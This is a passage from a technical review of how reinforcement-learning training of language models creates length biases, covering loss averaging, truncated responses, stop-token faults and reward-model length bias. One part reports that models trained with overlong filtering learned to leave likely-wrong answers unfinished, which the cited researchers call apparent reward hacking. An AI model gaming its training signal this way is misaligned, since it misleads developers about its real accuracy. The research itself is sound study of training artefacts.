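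The audit describes the code as it was in early 2025, and defaults can change. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Balanced Aggregation* that verl's default is to average over all tokens in the group, as DAPO does.

### Equal weight for tokens or for responses

The choice of divisor is still in dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, attributes growing responses to DAPO-style averaging. It recommends averaging within each response first, so that long and short answers "pull equally". As the table shows, that rule does give them equal total weights, but the weight of the single token that ends a response still depends on the response's length. The guide also warns that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, which happens under the rule it recommends.

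*HISPO* (2026) notes that under DAPO's rule, longer-than-average responses contribute more to the gradient. Huang and colleagues show that this makes the balance between right and wrong responses depend on their lengths. If wrong answers average 1,500 tokens and right ones 500, wrong answers get, on average, three times the weight of right ones. They propose averaging over tokens separately within the right and wrong responses, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each group.

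Huang and colleagues call the imbalance a bias and report that it often made training less stable. But an exact policy gradient also gives a long response more total weight, since it contains more decisions, so the larger total does not mean that the model is pushed towards longer responses. In the example of the lost response, the push on stopping depends only on the weights of two competing tokens, not on the other 900.

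### Is uniform credit to blame?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO rewards verbosity because it combines length scaling with the assumption that every token in a response deserves equal credit. In their experiments, training that included wrong answers produced longer responses than training on right answers alone.

The length scaling alone is enough to explain the bias. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that, at any point in a text, the gradient ∇ log π is zero when averaged over the tokens the model might draw. Multiplying this gradient by something the next token cannot affect therefore adds noise to the update but does not change its average. So giving every token equal credit for the final result leaves the expected gradient correct, even if some tokens had no effect on that result.

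The effect of the factor 1/T does not average out, because the next token can affect T. An EOS token fixes T at the current length, while any other token makes it larger.

### The PPO theorem of Fatemi and colleagues

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derive a similar prediction for PPO using a different argument, about how PPO estimates advantages.

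Let V(s) be the value network's forecast in state s. With γ = 1, the change in the forecast at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, sets the token's advantage to

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is a noisy estimate, equal to the actual return minus the value network's forecast. A smaller λ reduces the noise by relying more on the value network, but this also brings in that network's errors.

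Let r be the reward at the end of a response of T tokens, and let R be the last δ, the difference between r and the final forecast. Suppose all earlier δ's are no larger than ε. The theorem concerns the average loss per token. For λ below 1 and large T, this is proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ)) + an error of order ε/(1 − λ).

With R = −1 and λ = 0.95, a common setting, the average loss without the error term is about 0.20 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.02 for one of 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when R is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

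The factor 1/T comes entirely from averaging. Before the proof divides by T, the contribution of R to the sum of the advantages is

R(1 − λᵀ) / (1 − λ),

which is −19.9 at 100 tokens and −20.0 at 1,000. If the software summed the loss over tokens, as the PPO formula prescribes, the tenfold difference would vanish. The theorem therefore describes PPO as the audited repositories implemented it.

A low loss on long responses also does not prove that training will produce more of them, because PPO changes the probabilities of tokens the model has already written and cannot lower the loss by choosing a larger T. At λ = 1, the theorem's average loss is −R at every length, apart from the error term, but averaging still favours long wrong answers because it gives the EOS token a weight of R/T.

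### What remains after summing

Even when the loss is summed over tokens instead of averaged, PPO has a second length bias if λ is below 1 and the value network is inaccurate.

Suppose a model always fails a problem and receives a reward of −0.5, but the value network predicts −0.4 throughout. An EOS token then has an advantage of −0.1. If the model instead continues and the response ends 100 tokens later, the continuing token has an advantage of −0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about −0.0006. Both actions lead to the same reward, but the update discourages stopping much more than continuing. The effect resembles discounting a negative reward, although γ is 1. It disappears once the network predicts −0.5, because all the advantages are then zero.

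The theorem of Fatemi and colleagues also requires the value network to make prediction errors. It assumes that R has the same sign as r, so the network's predictions must stay too high on failed problems and too low on solved ones. The researchers argue that penalizing changes to the value network keeps its predictions too close to zero. On problems that a model always fails, the pressure on length therefore depends on how slowly the network learns.

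### Lowering the probability of the final token

The second theorem concerns GRPO. If a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its final token reduces the loss, and if the advantage is positive, raising that probability reduces the loss. The proof holds every other token fixed.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to any token in the response, whatever the divisor. Fatemi and colleagues go too far in calling a negative advantage a sufficient condition for encouraging longer responses. In the example of the lost response, every advantage is negative, yet with equal weights per token, the push against stopping and the push against continuing cancel. They fail to cancel only if the weights differ or if continuing leads to a different score.

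Fatemi and colleagues point out that GRPO also creates no length incentive when all responses in a group fail, because their advantages are then zero. Its bias towards long wrong answers therefore comes from problems that the model sometimes solves.

### The objection to Liu, Chen and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues reject the explanation based on 1/T. They argue that as a response gets longer, the numerator grows with the denominator because the sum has more terms, so the relationship between length and loss is less simple than Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest.

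When the loss is averaged over the T tokens of a response with advantage A, each token has weight A/T, so the response contributes A in total at any length. Length can still affect the decision to stop, because that decision depends on individual tokens, whose weights vary with T.

The third theorem of Fatemi and colleagues contains the same factor. It compares the first tokens of a short and a long correct answer with equal advantages, and its condition includes the ratio of the answers' lengths. Under similar conditions, the short answer generally receives stronger reinforcement. The two papers therefore agree on the direction of GRPO's effect, and the objection does not refute the explanation by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Fatemi and colleagues rightly note that removing the division without replacing it makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, but dividing by a constant avoids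 this.

### Why GSPO can shorten responses

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It uses one ratio per response,

s = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/T),

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, show that the factor 1/T survives in GSPO's gradient. Yet in one comparison, their model's responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

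They attribute the difference to clipping. Their settings clip the ratio to between 0.998 and 1.0025. Suppose training has moved every response's ratio by 0.0022 in the intended direction. A right answer at 1.0022 is within this range and still contributes to the update, but a wrong answer at 0.9978 is outside it and contributes nothing. Right answers then dominate the update, and the factor 1/T gives short ones the strongest push per token.

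Other work supports the focus on clipping. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the normalised ratio no longer exactly corrects for the difference between the old and current models. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), removing the ratio as a weight but keeping it for clipping left the learning curves mostly unchanged.

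This explanation requires several updates on the same batch of responses, because on the first update every ratio is 1, which is inside the clipping range. It also requires clipping to remove more wrong responses than right ones.

Liu, Yin and colleagues also claim that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. Accuracy alone does not have this effect under GRPO's normalised advantages. If one response in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones has an advantage of −0.26. The positive and negative totals are equal in size, and Huang and colleagues show algebraically that this holds at any accuracy. Something else must upset the balance, such as uneven clipping. Right responses also have limited room to shrink, since they must still contain the answer, while wrong ones can grow until they reach the length limit.

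Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the factor 1/T and leaves GSPO's clipping in place.

### Why summing can lengthen responses

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. They summed the loss over tokens in the first stage to encourage longer responses, then later divided it by response length to stop the growth. When they compared the two rules on a smaller model, summing lengthened responses and dividing kept length flat, which seems to contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues.

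They explain that a longer response produces a larger gradient. But that gradient is spread over more token choices, and in the example of the lost response, summing over tokens favors neither longer nor shorter responses. The larger total gradient therefore cannot explain the growth in length by itself.

A better explanation is that longer responses were more often correct. The training started from a base model that wrote short answers, and the researchers gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. If continuing leads to more correct answers, C is greater than S, and the exact gradient lowers the stopping probability. Dividing by length weakens this effect, because each token in a long correct answer gets a small weight.

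Tang and colleagues limit the ratio only from above, at 5, and tokens beyond the limit still contribute to the gradient. Clipping therefore does not remove wrong responses here, although it can in GSPO.

Both claims can therefore hold, because removing the division by response length ends the pressure towards long wrong answers but also strengthens what the model learns from long right ones. Whether responses grow overall depends on how much the extra reasoning helps. The argument of Liu, Chen and colleagues applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but it doesn't depend on clipping and holds from the first update.

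Tang and colleagues observed that responses grew longer even on simple problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. This fits the account less well, because more tokens could hardly raise the score on those problems. Training on hard problems may also lengthen responses to easy ones, since one network handles both and the reward for accuracy does not discourage the extra length. The comparison does not test that possibility.

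### A distortion without a stated goal

GRPO's division by length can be rewritten so that it looks like a length incentive. Let R now be a response's reward, and b the group's average reward. If b stays fixed during an update, and clipping and the standard deviation are left aside, GRPO takes the step that an exact policy gradient would take for a different reward:

(R − b) / T.

With b = 0.5, this substitute reward is +0.005 for a right answer of 100 tokens and +0.0005 for one of 1,000. For wrong answers of the same lengths, it is −0.005 and −0.0005. An agent that maximised this reward would have an incentive to keep right answers short and make wrong answers long.

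But no developer chose that reward, and its values change as the model improves because they depend on b, the model's current success rate. Two equally accurate models still have the same stated return, however long their responses are. A programmer can remove the length pressure by changing a divisor in the loss, without changing the reward. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish such effects from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward itself, because these effects come from how the software computes the loss.

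The division is therefore an optimisation bias, meaning that it distorts learning even though the objective has no length term. It should not produce a general preference for long or short responses, because it pushes the lengths of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. It could still have a lasting effect on the model's behaviour, because updates change the network whether or not they follow the stated reward.

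## Evidence from training code: stop tokens and cut-off responses

Many responses in training hit the length limit before they reach an end-of-sequence token. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which about 40% of a reasoning model's responses hit an 8,000-token limit at the start of training. Developers have to decide how to score these unfinished responses, and their decision can create a length incentive that is not part of the task.

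### Cutting off a response is not the same as finishing it

Developers of simulated robots and games also cut episodes short, mainly to restart the agent from varied positions. Their software often records the cut-off as if the task had ended, so it counts all later reward as zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common mistake. If r is the reward for a step and s′ is the state it leads to, the value network should learn to predict

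- r, if the task ended at s′
- r + γV(s′), if only the time limit intervened.

V(s′) is the network's forecast of the reward that would have followed, and the researchers call using this forecast bootstrapping. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The same mistake can teach a language model to stop too soon. Suppose a model has written 7,000 tokens under an 8,000-token limit. If it stops now and guesses, it is right half the time, so the score for stopping, S, is 0.5. If it continues, it finishes before the limit half the time, and 80% of its finished answers are right. If cut-off responses get zero reward, the average score for continuing, C, is 0.4, so an exact gradient raises the probability of stopping. Without the limit, C would be 0.8, and the gradient would lower that probability.

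The true value of continuing is 0.4 if people will use the model with the same token limit as in training, and Pardo and colleagues would then treat the limit as part of the task. If people will allow 32,000 tokens, 0.4 is half the true value.

Most language-model training cannot apply the correction. Yang, Jiang and colleagues give the standard definition, in which an episode ends at an EOS token or the maximum length, with no distinction between the two. They also observe that nearly all methods learn from a response's actual score rather than from forecasts. Even PPO's value network would have to forecast what follows a text at the limit, and training includes no examples of that. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states so that an agent sees enough of its environment to predict reliably, but a response always starts at its first token.

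### When the model cannot see the limit

An agent that cannot tell how much time remains may be unable to learn the best behaviour. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap, where it receives a penalty of 1 for every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent without a clock cannot tell that step from the others, so the best it can do is never jump. When the hopping robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but made it fall.

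A language model has an advantage over the agent without a clock, since its input includes everything it has written so far. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies, so a model could in principle learn where a fixed limit lies without being told. It would have only its own token count to go on, unlike an agent that finishes early near a context limit it knows about.

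Models adapt to length limits during training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses initially exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the share fell as training went on. This does not show that the model had learned where the limit was, because stopping a little sooner in every response would produce the same decline.

### Penalties for a missing ending

OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human feedback did not end an episode at the EOS token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of that code, explains that the software always sampled a fixed number of tokens, 24 in the main tasks. It then cut the text at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and gave any response without a full stop in that range a fixed score of −1. OpenAI used this rough substitute for the end of a sentence to make the texts easier for people to judge.

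Later code applied the same idea to the EOS token. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They gave −1 to any summary that had no EOS token within 53 tokens, and suspect that OpenAI did the same. This "EOS trick", as they call it, discourages long summaries and gives a defined reward to summaries without an EOS token. Their reward model learned to score a summary only at its EOS token, so its output at any other token has no defined meaning. In practice, those outputs were almost always negative.

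A fixed score of −1 for an unfinished response is a penalty only if a finished one would score higher. For one post in the paper, a reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning and 2.9 to one from the model after it. The earlier model would have scored higher on that post by failing to finish. The same rule can therefore discourage stopping early in training and encourage it later, once the model's summaries improve enough to score above −1.

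TRL, Hugging Face's training library, can score a cut-off response and then subtract a fixed penalty. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends this penalty and sets it to 1 in the examples, but the library leaves it off by default. With a penalty of 1, a model still gains by not finishing if the cut-off response scores more than one point above the finished one. One point is small on that scale, since two finished summaries on the same page score 3.9 and 6.8. With the penalty off, the incentive depends entirely on how the reward model scores unfinished text, which it was never trained to score.

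### Zero reward for cut-off responses

With automatic checks, the simplest treatment is to give a cut-off response the same zero as a wrong answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* works out what this rewards. For each prompt,

expected reward = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish).

A model can therefore raise its score by finishing more often, even if it reasons no better. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are right, the expected reward is 0.42. If 90% finish and only 55% of those are right, the expected reward rises to 0.495.

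During the first 100 steps of the Skywork run, accuracy on the training problems rose, mainly because fewer responses hit the length limit. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same steps and began to recover only later. By the end of the first stage, the average response length in tests with a 32,000-token limit had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, remained similar.

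When the researchers raised the length limit in later training stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved. The earlier shortening looks like an adjustment to the incentives under the lower limit, which a different limit could reverse.

### Leaving cut-off responses out of the loss

Giving cut-off responses zero reward can penalize sound reasoning for being long. Some developers therefore leave these responses out of the loss, a practice called overlong filtering. But this can also remove the penalty for responses that never end.

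Suppose a model writes eight responses to one problem. Early in each response, it chooses between two tokens with equal probability. One leads to an answer and the other to an endless loop. Four responses finish, two right and two wrong, and the other four loop until they reach the length limit. The table gives the GRPO advantages under three rules, with every token weighted equally. The last row gives the total push on the model's raw score for the token that leads to an answer.

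| | Zero reward | Out of the loss, but still in the group average | Out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right answers, each | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Two wrong answers, each | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Four endless responses, each | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total push towards finishing | +2.31 | +1.15 | 0 |

Leaving the endless responses out of both the loss and the average removes the pressure entirely. The advantages of the finished responses sum to zero and the endless ones contribute nothing, so the update favours neither path.

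The effect is worse once the model has made an error it will not recover from. Finishing then earns −1 and looping earns 0, so the update favours looping. In effect, training maximises accuracy among finished responses, which the model can raise by not finishing responses that would be wrong.

Skywork's researchers tested all three rules at the 8,000-token limit. When they left cut-off responses out of both the loss and the average, the share of cut-off responses rose steadily. Accuracy among finished responses also rose, but accuracy over all responses fell. They describe this as apparent reward hacking. The rule that kept cut-off responses in the average gave results between those of the other two, as in the example. None of the rules gave better accuracy at 32,000 tokens, so the researchers chose zero reward, which at least made responses shorter.

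### When filtering helps

Other experiments favour filtering. *DAPO* reports that it made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

The length of the limit may explain part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares filtering out cut-off responses with giving them a negative reward, at four limits. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially cut off. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward scored higher, with 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding test. A short limit cuts off many responses that would have succeeded, so penalising them gives the model misleading feedback. As the limit grows, this happens less, and the penalty falls more often on responses that would have failed anyway.

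*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a similar decline in the benefit, but different effects on length. Filtering made responses longer at a 20,000-token limit and shorter at 8,000, whereas in the Skywork experiments, responses at the 8,000-token limit shortened less with filtering. Skywork started with a model that already reasoned at length, while this comparison started with Qwen3-8B and its base version. Filtering removes the direct penalty for exceeding the limit, but the finished responses still affect length. If the correct ones tend to be shorter than the incorrect ones, training only on finished responses can shorten the model's output.

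The same paper suggests that filtering helps a model learn when to end. Repetitive responses that could not terminate made up a growing share of cut-off responses without filtering, whereas their share fell and stayed low with it. But that share can also fall because more non-repetitive responses reach the length limit, so this measurement does not establish that the model stopped more reliably.

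*DAPO* also introduces a graded penalty that starts before the cut-off. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the penalty grows linearly from 0 to −1. It is added to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Adding this penalty to a system that already used filtering and modified clipping raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%.

Inside the penalty zone, each token lowers the reward by about 0.00024. On this reward scale, a 500-token check that raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points adds 0.10 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.12, so the model gets a higher expected reward by skipping it. The same check incurs no penalty before token 16,384.

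Of the three ways to treat cut-off responses, only DAPO's graded penalty favors ending an attempt early when it is unlikely to succeed. Under DAPO, a response that reaches 20,480 tokens without an answer scores −2, one point less than an early wrong answer. Giving cut-off responses zero reward scores them the same as early wrong answers, and excluding them from both the loss and the average makes running to the limit better than answering wrongly.

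### Stop tokens that training overlooks

All these treatments assume that the model can produce an EOS token. Mistakes in preparing the training data can prevent it from learning to do so, even before reinforcement learning begins.

Many developers use the EOS token as padding, the filler that makes texts the same length. This is a mistake because the software ignores padding when it computes the loss. It then ignores the real EOS token too, so the model never learns to end its responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often continues without stopping, and they recommend a separate padding token.

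A model can also learn to stop too early if training code adds an EOS token where the response should continue. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes shortening a model's reasoning by training it on the marker that closes the reasoning, while excluding the reasoning itself from the loss. Each example needed only the text up to that marker. But the training library, Axolotl, adds an EOS token to every example and always includes it in the loss. Cutting the examples at the marker would have taught the model to end its response there without giving an answer, so the team kept the answers in the examples.

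### Two models with different stop tokens

Training can also suppress an EOS token that a model has already learned to use. This happened when Yang, Yu and colleagues used on-policy distillation with a student and a teacher that stopped with different tokens. On-policy distillation is closely related to reward-based training, but it uses the teacher's token probabilities instead of a reward and doesn't score the finished response.

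Their main student was the base version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had learned to follow instructions. At each of 200 training steps, the student wrote four responses to each of 16 maths problems. Each token y that it wrote received the signal

A = log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y),

in place of an advantage.

For example, suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its own EOS token a probability of 0.8. The teacher, whose probabilities here are made up, gives that token only 0.001 but gives its own EOS token 0.9. The teacher is more likely to stop than the student, yet the student's EOS token receives log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7. If the student continues instead, its next token receives about −0.7 on average, provided the two models agree on the relative probabilities of the possible continuations. Training therefore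 discourages both actions, but stopping much more than continuing.

In the experiment, this pressure drove the student's probability for its own EOS token from about 0.8 to nearly zero, and responses grew to the 7,168-token limit. The student had almost no chance to learn the teacher's token instead. Even if all 12,800 responses had reached the limit, a student that gave the teacher's token a probability of 10⁻¹¹ at every position would have had less than one chance in a thousand of ever producing it.

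Yang, Yu and colleagues tried four fixes:

1. The software accepts either token as a stop.
2. The teacher's probabilities for all EOS tokens are added together and assigned to the student's own token.
3. The training signal adds up the EOS probabilities in both models and treats stopping as a single action.
4. The teacher's probabilities change as in fix 2, and the software also prevents the student from producing any other EOS token.

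The first fix made almost no difference, because training still penalised the student's own token and the student almost never produced the other one. The other three worked about equally well, keeping response lengths much closer to the teacher's and preventing the student's stopping probability from collapsing. In the example above, the third fix changes the signal for stopping from −6.7 to log(0.901/0.8), or about +0.12.

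Comparing the two models' settings does not always reveal this fault. Google's Gemma 3 base and instruction-following versions list the same two EOS tokens, but each mainly uses a different one. Responses grew longer with this pair too, and the third fix restored reliable stopping without making the student adopt the teacher's token. It also helped Llama 3.2, although that student's responses remained noticeably longer than the teacher's.

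The student failed to stop because of a fault in how its vocabulary encoded stopping. The fixes that worked only changed the training signal so that two tokens with the same meaning counted as equivalent, without penalising length or rewarding brevity. A preference for long responses would not explain why this change made the responses shorter.

### Growth that the mismatch does not explain

A mismatch between the teacher's and student's EOS tokens is not always harmful, and matching them does not always prevent long responses. Yang, Yu and colleagues also studied K2-Horizon, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, using the final version as the teacher and earlier versions as students. Students from the middle and later stages already gave the teacher's EOS token a substantial probability, and they kept stopping normally.

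Early in the run, the student mainly used a different stop token from the teacher's, but it produced the teacher's often enough to learn it. Later, its probabilities for both tokens fell towards zero, and almost all its responses eventually reached the length limit. The same happened, more gradually, when the researchers treated the two tokens as a single action. They leave open what caused this late growth in response length.

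They do offer a possible reason for a smaller, earlier rise in length that remained after the fix. The signal for each token measures disagreement with the teacher at that token only. If a student continues, it will probably disagree with the teacher again later, and stopping would avoid this. A signal that counted future disagreement would add a push towards stopping equal to

(stopping probability) × (expected future disagreement).

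This term is never negative, so leaving it out always favours continuing, compared with including it. This effect shrinks as the student comes to resemble the teacher, which fits a temporary rise in length. The KL penalty differs in the same way depending on whether it is part of the reward or a separate term in the loss.

These experiments covered only single responses to maths problems, where every EOS token has the same effect. In a conversation or a task with tools, one token may end the model's turn while another passes control to a tool. The researchers warn that treating these tokens as a single action could disrupt the exchange.

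### Inserting a token that ends the reasoning

Software can also insert a token to try to stop a model, as ESTAR does with the marker that closes the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning after the inserted marker, then write a second marker before giving the final answer.

They tested two such methods on four models and five sets of maths and science problems. Averaged over the problem sets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B wrote another marker in 1% to 3% of cases, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 16% to 28%, and QwQ-32B in 23% to 34%. The two 14-billion-parameter models differed greatly, so size alone does not explain the results.

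The researchers also compared end-of-reasoning markers inserted by software with those that DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model wrote itself. On one set of maths problems, the model never wrote a second marker after ending its reasoning on its own. When the software inserted the first marker, the model wrote a second one more often the more reasoning had been cut off, reaching about 40% of the time when at least nine-tenths was cut. The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning, including the word "Wait", which these models often write when they reconsider a step.

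Part of the cause seems to be attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Koh and colleagues increased attention to the inserted marker while the model wrote its answer. The model then resumed reasoning on only 19% of the 99 maths problems where it had done so before. Increasing attention to other nearby tokens did not have the same effect. Accuracy on those 99 problems fell from 92% to 80%, but it rose from 86% to 90% on the other 401, leaving overall accuracy at about 87%.

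## Experiments with reward models and human preference data

No program can check whether a reply to an open-ended request is good, so developers train reward models on comparisons between responses. If the longer response wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, the reward model can learn to give longer responses higher scores. Fine-tuning uses these scores as the reward, so this creates an incentive for the language model to write longer responses.

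### How a slight tilt grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that always picking the longer answer matches people's choices 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a data set in which people compared answers to general questions.

If length were the only feature that predicted these choices, the fitted reward model would score the longer answer higher by a gap g with σ(g) = 0.557, so g would be about 0.23. The model would therefore rank the longer answer first in every pair, even though people chose it in only 56% of them.

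Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

For β = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a 56-to-44 split in the data could lead the model to give the longer answer almost every time.

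### The study by Singhal and colleagues

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three data sets. WebGPT contains human judgements, and Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each comparison, with instructions that made one better than the other.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
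| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

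To find how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, gains within these ranges made up only 2% of the total, so nearly all the improvement came from longer answers.

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. But tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was still only 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to get longer.

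The researchers then replaced the reward model with a score for length alone,

1 − |T/L − 1|,

where T is the number of tokens and L is a target, set to 156 for WebGPT. Judges built from OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's answers. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three data sets. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons therefore gave little measurable advantage over counting tokens.

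These judges did not always prefer longer answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length-only reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56%. Answers from training without the KL penalty averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to make its answers longer. Training for length may therefore have made the answers more informative.

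### The reward gained per token

On WebGPT, the mean score rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while the mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. The gain per extra token was

0.70 / 130 ≈ 0.0054.

A separate analysis in the paper puts the total gain at 0.82, or 0.0063 per token.

This ratio is only a correlation. PPO changed the content of the answers along with their length, and nobody added tokens to a fixed answer and scored it again. The extra tokens may have added facts, examples or a more confident tone that the reward model scored highly. Padding an answer with 100 meaningless tokens might not raise its score at all, so the ratio does not measure the effect of length alone on reward.

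On WebGPT, responses could not exceed 156 tokens in training but could reach 256 in testing, where the trained model averaged 230. The model had almost no training in ending answers of that length, so a weakened tendency to stop may have contributed to the increase in length, along with the reward.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues first tried changing the reinforcement learning by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, leaving long outputs out of training and penalizing length. Answers always remained longer than the starting model's, except when training failed to raise the reward. This happened with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack. Leaving out long outputs worked only on WebGPT.

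Some of the successful runs still removed much of the extra length with little effect on the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards gave answers of 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges chose them over ordinary PPO's answers 49% of the time. No single change worked on all three data sets.

Next, the researchers changed the comparison data. They discarded pairs until the preferred answer was as often shorter as longer, by similar amounts. This brought different results on each data set:

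- On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing.
- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.
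- On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

The Stack result is the clearest evidence that PPO can improve answers without lengthening them, provided that the comparisons contain something else to learn.

Adding mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer belonged to another question, also helped. It roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

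The reward models' confidence during training suggests why their reliance on length was so hard to remove. For most pairs, the predicted gap in scores stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small set of easy examples could therefore have an outsized effect on the score.

PPO does not inevitably make responses longer. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO using this model did not lengthen the responses.

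### Do people want the information or the length?

A longer answer can give more reasons, examples and evidence, so people who choose it may be judging correctly. A reward model trained on their choices would then be measuring quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero.

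Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of information from the effect of length. GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions, then judged them against its ordinary answers. Ordinary answers repeated three times, which were longer but contained no new information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

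Only the copying test changes length while keeping the information the same. But the repeated text is an obvious fault, so the test shows only that length could not make up for blatant repetition. Length may still have had an influence. The comparison of detailed and concise answers changes both length and information, so it cannot separate their effects. GPT-4's judgements may also differ from people's.

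Singhal and colleagues compared answers of equal length. This shows how much improvement remains once length is held fixed, but it counts everything that comes with length, including useful information, as an effect of length. Balancing the comparison data by length has the same limitation, since it can remove a sound reason for preferring long answers along with an unsound one. A correlation between length and score also doesn't show whether the score rises because of length itself or because of what longer answers contain.

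An ideal experiment would score two versions of a response that differed only in length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such pairs are difficult to make, because cutting a response from 100 tokens to 50 almost always changes what it says.

### Length bias in recent reward models

Mathematics makes it easier to test for length bias, because a correct solution can be short or long. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: an incorrect one, a correct one of about 171 words and a wordier correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should rank each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often.

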